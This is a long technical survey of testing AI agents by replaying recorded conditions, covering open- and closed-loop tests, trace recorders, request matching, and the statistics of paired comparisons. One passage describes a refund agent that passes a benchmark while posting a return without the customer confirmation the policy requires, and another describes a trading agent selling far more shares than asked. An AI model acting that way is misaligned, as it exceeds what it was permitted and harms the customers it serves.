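# Testing AI agents by replaying recorded real-world conditions

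## What recorded replay is, and how it differs from scripted and live tests

Recorded replay tests an AI agent by capturing the circumstances of one real run and presenting them again later, either to the same agent or to a different one. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, each based on what it has observed so far, such as a driving system or a customer-service model that looks up orders and issues refunds. For the customer-service model, testers would record what the customer wrote, what the order database returned, and how long each answer took. Programmers have long debugged ordinary software this way. With agents, testers can also use replay to compare two versions on the same recording.

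Replay is needed because live conditions change between tests. Suppose a shop runs version A of its customer-service agent on Monday and version B on Thursday, and B settles four percentage points more of its refund requests. B may be better, or Thursday's customers may have had simpler requests, or a payment service that kept timing out on Monday may have recovered. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the same problem with coding agents. The company's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the delay in reaching the model varies with traffic, though this is an anecdote and they did not measure it. They did measure the effect of computing resources. The same Claude model, on the same tasks from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than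 under strict limits. For public benchmarks, they recommend running at several times and on several days to average out the noise. But averaging takes many runs, and no live customer comes back twice with the identical problem. Replay instead tests each version under the same recorded conditions.

### One refund, tested three ways

Conditions are everything outside the agent that affects its result, such as delays, other road users, web pages, tool responses and users. A trace is the record of the conditions, actions and responses from one real run. Tests differ in where their conditions come from, which the example of a single refund can show.

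In one customer-service task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle priced at 54.04 and exchange two other items. Her instructions, which the agent never sees, tell her to raise both matters together and to be very brief. This is a scripted profile, meaning that the tester writes the conditions rather than capturing them from one real run. The simplest script is a planned dialogue with canned tool replies, so the customer's lines and the database's answers are the same whatever the agent does. The script in *τ-bench* is looser, because a language model improvises the customer's wording and a working database program responds to the agent's requests. Scripts can also branch. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), one simulated shopper is told to get angry and swear a few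 times if the agent says that a request is not possible.

For a recorded replay, the shop would take the trace of a real refund from last month and feed its contents to the new version of the agent. The trace can include events that a scriptwriter might not have thought of, such as a customer changing her mind halfway or a payment service answering late. But the customer's recorded replies were to the old version. If the new version asks for an order number where the old one asked for an email address, the recorded reply is still an email address, and the conversation stops making sense. The point at which the tested agent acts differently from the recorded run is called the divergence. After that point, the recording is safe to use only for conditions that are exogenous, meaning that they would have been the same whatever the agent did.

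In live operation, the agent acts on its own in a real, changing environment, where it deals with real customers and orders and spends the shop's money.

Some tests fall between these forms. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses recorded sessions to build simulated users of coding agents, who can respond to actions the original agent never took. A shop could do the same with its refund customer. However, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that customers played by language models are unreliable substitutes for human customers.

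A separate distinction concerns feedback. In an open-loop test the agent's actions do not change what it is shown next: the tester presents the recorded conversation up to the customer's third message, notes what the new version would do, and carries on with the recorded fourth message regardless. In a closed-loop test they do change it. Once the agent posts the return, the order's status changes, and a second attempt to return the same order fails. Canned replies make an open-loop test, a working copy of the database makes a closed-loop one, and live operation is closed-loop by nature. The choice can matter a good deal. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), which deals with learned simulators that predict what a robot will observe next, notes that many of them look strong open-loop and degrade sharply closed-loop. (The literature does not use the words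 uniformly. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), "open-loop" describes an agent that sees one initial observation and then carries out a fixed plan.)

### Three sources of variation

When two refund scores differ, the difference can come from the agent's own randomness, from the conditions, or from the interaction of the two, meaning that particular conditions suit one agent better than another. A standard way to write this is to express the score of agent *a* under conditions *c* as a sum:

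$$Y_{ac} = \mu + \alpha_a + \gamma_c + (\alpha\gamma)_{ac} + \varepsilon$$

Here μ is the overall average, α the agent's general quality, γ the ease of the conditions, (αγ) what this agent gains or loses under these particular conditions, and ε the part that changes when the same agent runs again under the same conditions.

The variation between runs is large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software bugs and found that a score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choice from a model's output, although some of it may come from tools and timing. Scores on single tasks vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *On the Reliability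 of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong agent solved about 78% of desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten.

In the same study, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to separate the effect of conditions from that of the agents' randomness. To test conditions, they made cosmetic changes to the desktop and measured the share of tasks that each agent solved three times out of three. The share fell from 61% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45% to 42% for GPT-5, and stayed at about 36% for Kimi 2.5. This pattern is consistent with an interaction between agent and conditions, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The researchers also tried to suppress the agents' randomness by using temperature 0 and a computing method that gives the same output for the same input. Two smaller models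 became more reliable and a third became less so. Suppressing an agent's randomness can therefore change the agent being tested.

In Anthropic's experiments, the memory limit affects which model looks better on one statistics task. Some models begin by installing a large set of software packages, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The models that install packages succeed when they have plenty of memory, but with little memory, the machine runs out before they have written any of the solution.

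If A runs on Monday and B on Thursday, the difference between their scores contains all of these terms. If both versions run on the same trace, γ cancels out, at least up to the divergence, but the interaction remains. One recorded refund cannot show whether B is better in general or only at that refund, so a comparison needs many traces and repeated runs on each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats these as two levels of sampling, in which evaluators estimate a pass rate for each case from repeated attempts and then average over cases.

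| Test of the refund agent | Agent's randomness | Conditions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned dialogue, canned tool replies | Varies | Fixed, as the tester wrote them | Shows only in situations the tester thought of |
| Recorded case, open-loop | Varies | Fixed, from one real run | Shows for that case, one decision at a time |
| Recorded case, closed-loop | Varies | Same start; later conditions depend on the agent | Shows for that case, if the simulated parts respond as the real ones would |
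| Real customers | Varies | Vary | Present in full, mixed with everything else |

None of the methods in the table holds the agent's randomness fixed. A tester can do so by playing back the model's own recorded outputs, but this tests only the code around the model. Live tests can avoid comparing A and B on different days by splitting customers at random between them over the same period. Anthropic runs such A/B tests on its coding agent alongside prepared evaluations. The random split balances conditions on average, but the two versions still serve different customers.

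### Repeatable is not the same as valid

A test is repeatable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if its result holds in the field. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a refund test that is completely repeatable but not valid. The paper's tool records an agent's calls to its model and its tools. In one of six example failures, an agent issues a refund whose amount is the order's identification number. When Chawla and Koul played back every recorded step, all 20 runs were identical. They then repaired the refund tool by capping the amount, but full playback still returned a failure because it used the recorded refund and never ran the repaired tool. When they replayed the model's first step but ran the tool live, the test distinguished repaired code from faulty code in all six cases. Chawla and Koul built these small cases with a deterministic stand-in for the model,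 so the 20 identical runs show that the playback mechanism works, but not that a real model would repeat itself.

The Mei Davis task can also pass an agent that breaks the shop's policy. Yao and colleagues mark a run as a success if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the customer the right amounts. They point out that an agent can meet this standard while posting the return without the explicit confirmation from the customer that the policy requires. Mei Davis does want to return the bottle, so the test would pass that agent every time. A real customer who had only asked how much she would get back would find her return had already gone through.

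Teams that build such tests do not always know how far to trust them. *CARE* (2026) evaluates production customer-service agents in a frozen simulation, which makes comparisons orderly. But the paper describes the simulator as "a modeled world, not a digital twin" and reports no measurement yet of how closely the simulated users, conversation lengths or failures match those in production.

Repeatability depends on what the tester compares. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 synthetic data-handling cases. All three runs reached the same final decision on 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that escalates to a human. Adding runs also makes full agreement less likely, even when the agent has not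 changed. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9<sup>k</sup> + 0.1<sup>k</sup>, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. Testers therefore need to know the noise floor, the difference between repeated runs of the same agent under the same nominal conditions, before they draw conclusions from a difference between versions.

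### From a frozen record to a limited release

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks and IT services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) rank test settings by realism and argue that the setting limits the claim a result can support. The same ranking can be applied to an agent that handles refunds. The least realistic setting is static question answering, which can test whether the model knows the returns policy. The next is trace replay, where the evaluator scores which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs. An agent that offers a refund before looking up the order loses marks here even if the refund is correct. In a sandbox, the agent's refund goes to a simulator or replay environment, where a bad decision has consequences but does no real harm. A live testbed is a running system that the tester controls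 and can inject faults into, and its responses change over time. In the most realistic setting, the agent acts on a small share of real traffic, with a defined warning signal and a way to undo its changes.

Bilal and colleagues use "trace replay" to mean scoring an agent's tool calls, which is narrower than recorded replay. They classify replaying a past incident from its frozen logs as a sandbox test. They based their ordering of test levels on a synthesis of other people's work, not on an experiment. They give good reasons why a sandbox result supports a stronger claim than a quiz result, but they don't estimate how often an agent that passes at one level passes at the next. Each step up also reduces control, because two agents on a running system no longer meet exactly the same responses.

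Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examine that trade in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. They argue that a score supports no definite claim until the evaluator has stated what is being tested (a model inside a fixed surrounding program, or a complete agent with its own prompts, memory and tools) and whether outside conditions are matched or deliberately varied. A team that wants to swap one model for another and keep everything else needs fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions. It can then conclude that one model beat the other under that configuration. A team choosing between two finished products can test them on live traffic under common rules and learn which did better there, but not whether the model was the reason. The paper draws a comparison with a wind tunnel, where engineers can rank two wing sections because the airflow is the same for both,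 though the ranking shows only how they performed in that airflow.

Zhu and colleagues accept that a sandbox may leave out what happens in deployment, but they argue that a fair comparison needs matched external conditions, not identical runs. They treat controlled and live tests as complementary evidence, neither of which can substitute for the other. They also concede that a test on supplied histories does not measure how an agent's own actions change what it sees later. This seems logically right, since replaying more refunds under fixed conditions cannot by itself establish how an agent will perform with next month's customers. But calling the tests complementary leaves open whether their results are closely related or unrelated, and a shop deciding whether to release version B needs to know which. Zhu and colleagues leave for further study whether their argument extends to safety-focused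 evaluations.

A replay may not reproduce the run it came from. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, rebuilt 71 failed runs in a simulated world of everyday apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 matched the originals on all their checks; when they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 did. A recording also may not hold for a different agent, which will sooner or later leave the recorded path. Finding out whether replay results predict live ones requires a check like the one in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which ranks several versions of a customer-service agent in simulation and compares the ranking with the same versions' order in production. Recordings also leave out some variation. For example, a library of last month's refunds contains only the problems that occurred that month. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025),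 in *Reality Check*, argue that static tests can hide failures that surface only in deployment or over longer periods.

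## How conditions are recorded and played back

To replay last month's refunds, a shop has to save everything its agent received from outside, then replace the model provider, the order database and the payment service with substitutes. The recording and the substitution both happen at the agent's boundary, the points where its program calls a language model, calls a tool, or takes in anything else it did not compute itself. Between those points, the program is ordinary code that normally does the same thing when given the same inputs.

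### Where the recorder sits

A developer can mark the boundary in the agent's own code. Chawla and Koul's tool Chronicle needs a one-line annotation on each function that calls a model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. Whenever an annotated function runs, Chronicle saves its input and output, along with details such as the model version and sampling settings. It labels each record by function name and occurrence, so if a loop calls the function "agent" three times, the records are agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3]. If the developer forgets to annotate a function, such as the one that contacts the payment service, it runs live during the replay and Chronicle raises no error.

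The recorder can also run outside the agent. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which sends the agent's network traffic through a proxy, a program that relays messages and keeps a copy of them. According to agrepl's *Getting Started* page, the developer only has to put "agrepl record" in front of the usual command. The tool then makes the agent's process trust the proxy's security certificate so that the proxy can read encrypted messages. A proxy records network calls that a developer might have forgotten to mark, but not when the agent reads the computer's clock or opens a local file.

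The open-source recorder NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) hooks into the software libraries that agents use to call models and send web requests. Recording both model calls and web requests can count the same event twice. If a model call times out and the library tries again, the agent has made one call but the network has carried two requests. Older releases therefore overcounted model calls, and newer ones tag each network attempt with the call it belongs to.

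A recorder should also avoid changing the run it records. One of NovaFabric's hooks used to read a streamed reply to the end to measure its size, so the agent received nothing until the stream had finished. Chawla and Koul checked for slowdowns by timing 50 recorded and 50 unrecorded calls to a small model on a laptop. The recorded calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds and the unrecorded calls 3,045, a difference well within the variation between calls.

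### What the trace has to contain

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, give a compact definition of a replayable trace. Their tool, SymTrace, records systems in which several agents work together, and stores

$$S = \langle T, s_0, c, G, O, R \rangle$$

where *T* is the task, *s*₀ the initial state, *c* the configuration, and *R* the requests to models and tools with the responses they received. *G* is a graph of which events depended on which, and *O* is the order in which they happened. For a refund, *T* is the customer's request and *s*₀ includes the order database as it stood before the agent touched it. SymTrace stores the order separately because the graph may allow several. Two agents might look up the order and the returns policy in either sequence, but only one sequence occurred.

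Some inputs, such as the current date, never appear as messages. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asked for her refund on day 25. If the shop replays the case a month later and the agent reads today's date, it will correctly refuse the refund and fail the test. In ActiveGraph, the system described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), developers must follow a rule that prevents this. The agent's code may not read the clock, draw random numbers or create new identifiers directly, and must take them from the recorded event or from a generator that repeats the same values. ActiveGraph detects violations only when a strict replay produces an event that differs from the recorded one, not when the code first runs. Hidden state can still be missed, such as the position of a random-number generator in the simulated apps that Liu and Lu rebuilt.

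The trace should also record the settings the program actually sent. Khatchadourian found that his logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests to Anthropic had omitted the temperature, so those results came from the provider's default. He also recommends storing the random seed, but warns that it does not guarantee that a remote service will return the same output again.

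Timing is easy to record but can easily be lost in playback. The event records in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) list time spent waiting in a queue separately from the time taken by the model, the tool and the final checker. But many replay tools return stored responses as fast as they can. If a payment service took 40 seconds to respond in the recording and the agent gives up after 30, an instant replay removes the delay that caused the timeout. Tests of network delay therefore have to play back the delays as well as the content.

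A recording system should also keep track of the events it misses. NovaFabric is built to let the agent continue if recording fails, which is sensible in production, and it counts dropped events in a separate file. Without that count, an empty list of tool calls could mean either that the agent called no tools or that the recorder missed the calls. Khatchadourian had a similar problem because his test program had rewritten the logs with empty tool outputs for cases where the decision changed between runs. He could not use those logs to check whether the agent's statements matched what the tools had returned.

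Real traces also contain real people's data. Chronicle removes secrets before it writes a record. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes a recorder that strips the headers carrying access keys. Docker says this makes the files safe to commit to version control, but they aren't safe if the body of the message contains a customer's name and address. NovaFabric scans its files for patterns that look like secrets and then scans the cleaned version again, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists passwords, several kinds of access token and personal data in general among the things it misses. A separate masking step can remove personal data.

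Protecting private data can make a recording harder to replay. By default, NovaFabric keeps only a digest of some tool results, a short code computed from the content. Comparing digests can show that a result changed, but the original result, such as an order record, cannot be recovered from its digest for playback. The replay tool must also redact new requests in the same way as the recorded ones. If the trace contains "[EMAIL]" and the new version's request contains the real address, the two will not match until the new request is redacted too. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for specifying and testing company agents, Song (2026) has an expert review each redacted response before it enters a test. Song wants these responses to keep the missing fields, conflicts and errors of the real data, because removing them would make the test too easy.

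### Matching a request to a stored response

During playback, the replay tool answers the agent's requests with stored responses. The simplest method is to return them in their original order. Song shows how this fails for agents. Suppose the old version of the refund agent looked up the order and then the returns policy, while the new version looks up the policy first. Neither lookup changes anything, so the swap is harmless. But an ordered replay answers the request for the policy with the order record, and the test fails for a reason unrelated to the new version's quality.

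Chronicle avoids this particular mix-up by counting separately for each function, so the first policy lookup receives the first stored policy. The problem returns if both lookups use the same function. Imagine a customer with two orders, 101 for a water bottle and 102 for a lamp, who wants to return the lamp. The old version looked up 101 and then 102, and the new version does the reverse:

| New version's request | Response played back in order | Response matched on arguments |
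|---|---|---|
| Order 102 | Order 101: bottle, 54.04 | Order 102: lamp, 120.00 |
| Order 101 | Order 102: lamp, 120.00 | Order 101: bottle, 54.04 |

An agent that relies on the first answer will refund 54.04 for a lamp that cost 120.00. Chronicle raises an error if the number of calls to a function changes, but here the function is still called twice. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this gap and suggest checking the order of the replayed calls, which the version they tested does not do.

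Song's alternative is a parameter-matching test double, a stand-in for the real service that chooses its response from the content of the request and the current state of the simulated session. One can write the rule as

$$r = R\big(t,\; N(a),\; s\big)$$

where *t* is the tool, *a* the arguments, *N* a function that puts them into a standard form, and *s* the state. Standardising prevents trivial mismatches, for instance when two requests list the same fields in a different order. It can also go too far. Khatchadourian notes that a changed account identifier usually matters, and warns against discarding fields just to make runs agree.

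The correct response to a request can depend on the system's state. A request for the status of order 102 should return "delivered" before the refund and "refunded" afterwards. A replay system that matches requests only by their arguments can't distinguish the two. The *deterministic replay* documentation for the agent tool Bernstein describes a common compromise for model calls, in which repeated identical requests receive the stored responses in the order they were recorded. For the refund, this works if the new version of the agent also checks the status once before the refund and once after. If it checks twice before the refund, the second check will return "refunded", and a careful agent may conclude that it has nothing left to do.

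SymTrace is stricter and requires a request to match in both position and standardised content, which suits its purpose of reconstructing one particular run. If used to compare two versions of an agent, this rule would treat the harmless swap as a divergence.

### When nothing matches

The tester has to decide in advance what happens when a new version of the agent makes a request that the old version never made, and this decision affects what the score means.

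The replay can stop when the agent leaves the recorded path, as it does in SymTrace. NovaFabric also stops by default, both when a request has no stored response and when the agent never requests a stored response. The second check would catch a new version that skips the fraud lookup. Stopping ensures that the agent never acts on a false answer, but it gives no result for the case. It also skews the sample. If the shop replays 100 refunds and the new version leaves the recorded path in 30, the shop can compare only the 70 in which both versions made the same requests, which leaves out much of what the update changed.

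The replay can return an error and let the agent continue. The test then measures how the agent handles a failed lookup, even though the real service might have answered. A new version of the agent that makes one extra, sensible check could therefore score worse than one that doesn't.

The replay can call the live service. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, has a testing tool with an "update" mode that does this and adds the new response to the recording. If the request only reads public data, the main drawback is that the test mixes old responses with current ones. If the request changes something, it can cost real money. ZenML's guide *Replay a failure and fork it*, which uses an agent that handles returns as its example, warns that its replay tool passes tool calls through to live services by default, so a replayed refund "refunds the card again".

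Replay tools differ in what they let run live. Mudasiru's agrepl allows no outgoing network traffic during replay. NovaFabric's September evaluation paper, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), states that its playback replaced only model responses, while tools still ran against live systems. The October release that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes can also replace many tool results. It runs any other tool call only if the operator has permitted that category of call, such as reading or writing. It reports unexpected network connections but still does not block them.

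Finally, a language model can invent the missing reply. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how models handle tool errors, uses this method only when it finds no stored response and cannot reach the live service. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, gives the model the eight most similar recorded requests and prompts it to write a plausible answer in the same format. The benchmark logs invented replies separately and never adds them to the recorded responses, so later runs do not reuse them as real data.

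*Firefly* (2026) builds practice tasks from real online services. In its simulator, a model handles requests that are close to a recorded one, and a request too different from anything on record returns an error. The researchers found that 78.9% of all responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical to the stored originals. If each response had that chance independently, about 31% of runs with five tool calls would contain only recorded responses (0.789<sup>5</sup>).

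How much harm invented tool responses do depends on how they are used. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator in which a model generates the tool responses, tested whether a model acting as judge could still tell successful runs from failed ones. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both settings. The simulated responses therefore led it to mistake successes for failures somewhat more often, though the test used only one set of tasks and one judge. Song is wary of basing a release decision on such results, because the simulator and the grader may miss the same problems, and wants any improvement confirmed in a trial on a small part of live traffic.

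Testers can apply different of these rules to different tools, for example by allowing live calls to read the returns policy but stopping the replay on an unmatched refund request. They should report the share of replays that had an unmatched request alongside the score, because a 90% success rate based entirely on recorded responses is not directly comparable to one where a model wrote a fifth of the responses.

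### Replaying the model, or only its environment

A replay can supply the model's outputs, the environment's responses, or both. Replaying the model's outputs tests only the surrounding code, such as the part that reads the model's request and passes an amount to the refund tool. Testing a new model or prompt requires running the model itself, with the replay supplying only the order records, policies and customer messages.

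In Mudasiru's evaluation, agrepl replays both. Across five workloads and 250 replays, he reports a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible, and a 98.3% drop in median time per step. With that reduction, a three-second step would take about 50 milliseconds, because no model has to run and no message has to cross the internet. The agrepl project page describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", although the agent's own program does run again.

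The test held the replies from the model and outside services fixed and cut off the network. A perfect score therefore shows that the tool stored the messages correctly and returned the right one each time. A recorder that lost or confused messages would make every later comparison useless. But because the 250 replays cover only five workloads, they are better evidence of how stable playback is than of how many kinds of agent it suits. The test did not compare replayed scores with live ones, so it cannot show whether replay predicts live performance.

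Chawla and Koul tested the repaired refund tool with a method they call cut-point replay. The tester picks any set of calls to run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the recorded results for the rest from the trace. In another of their examples, a trading agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's first output, which contains the mistaken order, and then runs the repaired trading tool live to see whether it blocks the sale. Chawla and Koul recommend using a sandbox for tools that can do damage.

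They then tested how many other faults this method would catch. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in their six examples, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Cut-point replay detected 51 of the changes, while replaying every call detected none because the tools never ran. Of the 141 changes that cut-point replay missed, 31 altered details the tests deliberately ignored. No test based on those recordings could have caught the other 110, because they affected code that the recorded input never used or made no difference to the decision on that input. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but each trace tests the code on only one input.

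Replaying a run up to a chosen step and running the rest afresh can also show whether a repair works or the agent just got lucky. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. When they reran the whole system from the start without any repair, the same failure came back only 68% of the time. A developer who changes the prompt and sees the failure disappear might therefore credit the change, when the failure would often have disappeared by chance. When SymTrace held the earlier steps fixed, the failure came back 81% of the time. Some variation is still expected because the later steps use a live model and live tools.

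ZenML's guide describes a routine based on the same idea. The tester first replays the original run unchanged and continues only if the result matches the original. She then changes one thing, such as the model, and replays the run again. If the unchanged replay differs from the original, something outside the recording is affecting the run, and she cannot attribute a later difference to her change.

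### Stating what a test held fixed

Under Khatchadourian's protocol, testers write down the choices described above before they compare anything. His replay specification lists the case, the model and where it runs, the prompt, the tool definitions, the program that reads the model's answer, the stopping rule, and the state of the environment. Testers also declare whether the agent will call its tools live or receive frozen responses, and what happens when a call matches no frozen response. If the tools can change the environment, testers reset it between attempts.

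The protocol must also specify what to compare between runs: the final decision, the tools used, their order, their arguments, or the returned values as well. Runs that use tools in the same order necessarily use the same tools, but neither the path nor the decision determines the other. In the data-handling results reported earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 often reached the same decision by different routes. When Khatchadourian gave agents 50 synthetic alerts about suspicious transactions, the open model GPT-OSS 20B used the same sequence of tools in all eight runs on 92% of the alerts but reached the same decision on only 86%, so it sometimes reached different decisions by the same route.

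The specification should include the program that reads the model's answer, because that program can affect which decision is recorded. In his tests, when the program found no valid decision in the model's text, it filled in the last option on the task's list. For the data-handling cases that option was "quarantine", the decision recorded in all three runs of the negative-price case. His logs do not record whether the model chose it each time or the program filled it in, so some of the measured agreement may come from the program.

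Zhong and colleagues take similar care with a suite of web, coding and small browser tasks. They label each run as live or replayed and link it to a "freeze record" that lists the versions of the task, model, environment and checker. Replay works differently for each type of task. It reproduces only summary statistics for small browser tasks, plays back the recorded events with a fixed checker for web tasks, and restores a snapshot of the code and its environment for coding tasks. Live and replayed runs must pass the same completeness checks before the researchers use them as evidence. In the main release, 930 records passed and 1,184 did not qualify, many of them trial runs and diagnostics that the researchers never meant to count.

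Because Zhong and colleagues kept the two kinds of run apart, they could see where the results disagreed. In a separate study on web tasks, they compared fixed variants of a controller, a program that generates the agent's actions, under the clean, replay-based baseline and under live conditions with a medium level of added stress. The ranking reversed in all 12 comparable combinations of serving software, random seed and budget, so a team that looked only at the clean runs would have picked the variant that did worse under live stress. The live runs differed from the baseline both in being live and in having added stress, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Zhong and colleagues claim the reversal only for the combinations they tested.

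## Theory: when a recording can stand in for the world

Running two versions of an agent on the same recorded conditions makes the comparison more precise, but it is correct only if both versions would have met those conditions. Statisticians and computer scientists worked out much of the theory for simpler systems, such as programs that pick a news article for each website visitor, and researchers are now applying it to language-model agents.

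### How much precision pairing adds

If *A* and *B* are the scores of two agents, the variance of the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. It is zero when the agents face unrelated conditions and usually positive when they face the same conditions, because a case that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for the other.

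Suppose each version's score has a standard deviation of 10 points across batches of refunds. If the versions handle separate batches, the variance of the difference between their scores is 100 + 100 = 200. If they handle the same batches and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80, and the variance of the difference falls to 200 − 2 × 80 = 40. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of one point, the shop would need to run each version on 200 separate batches or 40 shared ones.

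When the two scores have equal variance, pairing multiplies the effective number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives this rule and tests it in a simulated economy, comparing tax policies with and without a universal basic income. The two runs in each pair started from the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's sequence of random events. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The estimated fall in wealth inequality was clearly distinguishable from zero when the 44 runs were analysed as 22 pairs, but not when they were analysed as independent.

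Pairing increases the variance of the difference if the correlation is negative. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) describes a sailor who must choose a route before knowing the wind. In an east wind, the first route takes 100 units of time on average and the second takes 1. In a west wind, they take 50 and 51. The wind that slows one route speeds up the other, so the correlation between the averages is −1 and pairing doubles the variance of the difference. The paper nevertheless presents this as a case where pairing helps, because it says the two durations are typically positively correlated. Pairing could also increase the variance when comparing two refund agents if each is good at the cases the other handles badly.

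Language models fall in between. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two equally variable models, this implies a correlation of about 0.5, so pairing halves the number of runs needed. Much of the remaining variance comes from the models' own randomness, which pairing does not remove but averaging repeated answers to each question reduces. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest reliably detectable difference is 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to such benchmarks, also recommends analysing the differences question by question.

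For tool-using agents, the gain from replay depends on how much of the variation in results comes from the tools. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured this in a simulated back office where a small model cancels orders, issues refunds and meets random tool failures. Differences in which failures occurred accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in the model's results before training and 44% to 53% after. Replaying the same failures for both sides of a comparison would remove that share. Sakib chose the failure rate and mix of faults, so the percentages won't carry over to a real shop.

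Pairing does not help estimate an agent's absolute success rate and can make the estimate worse. If the failures explain 35% of the variance, eight runs that share one set of failures are about as informative about the success rate as 2.3 runs with separate failures (8/(1 + 7 × 0.35) ≈ 2.3). A shop that replays a few recorded refunds many times may therefore learn which version is better but not how often either will succeed.

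### What the recorded conditions must satisfy

All of this assumes that the replayed conditions are exogenous. To see what goes wrong otherwise, write the agent's next observation as

$$o_{t+1}=f(o_t,\,a_t,\,u_t)$$

where *o*<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> the agent's action and *u*<sub>t</sub> the outside conditions. Suppose the old agent took action *a*<sub>t</sub> and the new one takes *a*′<sub>t</sub>. The new agent should next see *f*(*o*<sub>t</sub>, *a*′<sub>t</sub>, *u*<sub>t</sub>), but an open-loop replay shows it *f*(*o*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *u*<sub>t</sub>). The outside conditions are correct and the action is wrong. This does no harm if the two actions are the same or if *f* does not depend on the action. Otherwise the agent sees a false observation, and at the next step *o* is wrong as well.

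A closed-loop replay can contain the same error in a less obvious place. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, examine simulators for video streaming, where an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each short chunk of video. The simulator recomputes how much video the player has in reserve, so it does respond to the algorithm. But it takes the download speed from a recording, and that speed depended partly on the old algorithm's choices. A connection takes time to speed up, so an algorithm that requests small chunks may never reach the speed that large chunks would have achieved. Alomar and colleagues divide the function into two parts:

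$$m_t=F_{\text{trace}}(a_t,\,u_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=F_{\text{system}}(o_t,\,m_t,\,a_t)$$

Here *m*<sub>t</sub> is the recorded speed and *u*<sub>t</sub> includes the link's capacity. The usual simulator computes the second part correctly but reuses the old *m*<sub>t</sub>. "CausalSim" calls the belief that this reuse is harmless the "exogenous trace assumption". The link's capacity would satisfy this assumption, but the recording contains only the speed. CausalSim instead estimates the hidden conditions, which cut the average error by more than half in the paper's tests.

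Sinclair and colleagues give conditions under which replay is valid for any agent. They divide the state into the outside inputs and the part that the agent's actions change. The agent's actions must not affect the inputs, and the tester must know the rule by which an input and an action produce the next state. Recorded inputs can then be "safely replayed to evaluate any learner policy", where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. One of their examples is a cloud company that assigns customers' virtual machines to physical servers. Placing one machine does not directly affect which requests arrive next, though they say this holds only "to a first-order approximation".

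### Weather, web pages, queues, drivers and users

Recorded weather can stand in for real weather because boats and cars don't change the wind, but the recording has to cover the places and times the agent would reach. A boat's log contains only the wind along its own route, and a slower boat would reach each point later. The replay must therefore look up the wind by position and clock time, not by step number.

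A published returns policy is also the same for every reader. If the old agent never opened the page, the replay lacks it, but the tester can add it afterwards because the agent had no influence on its content. The content of a shopping basket or an order-status page, however, depends on what the agent has already done. Even a public page can change if the agent requests it so often that the site blocks further visits.

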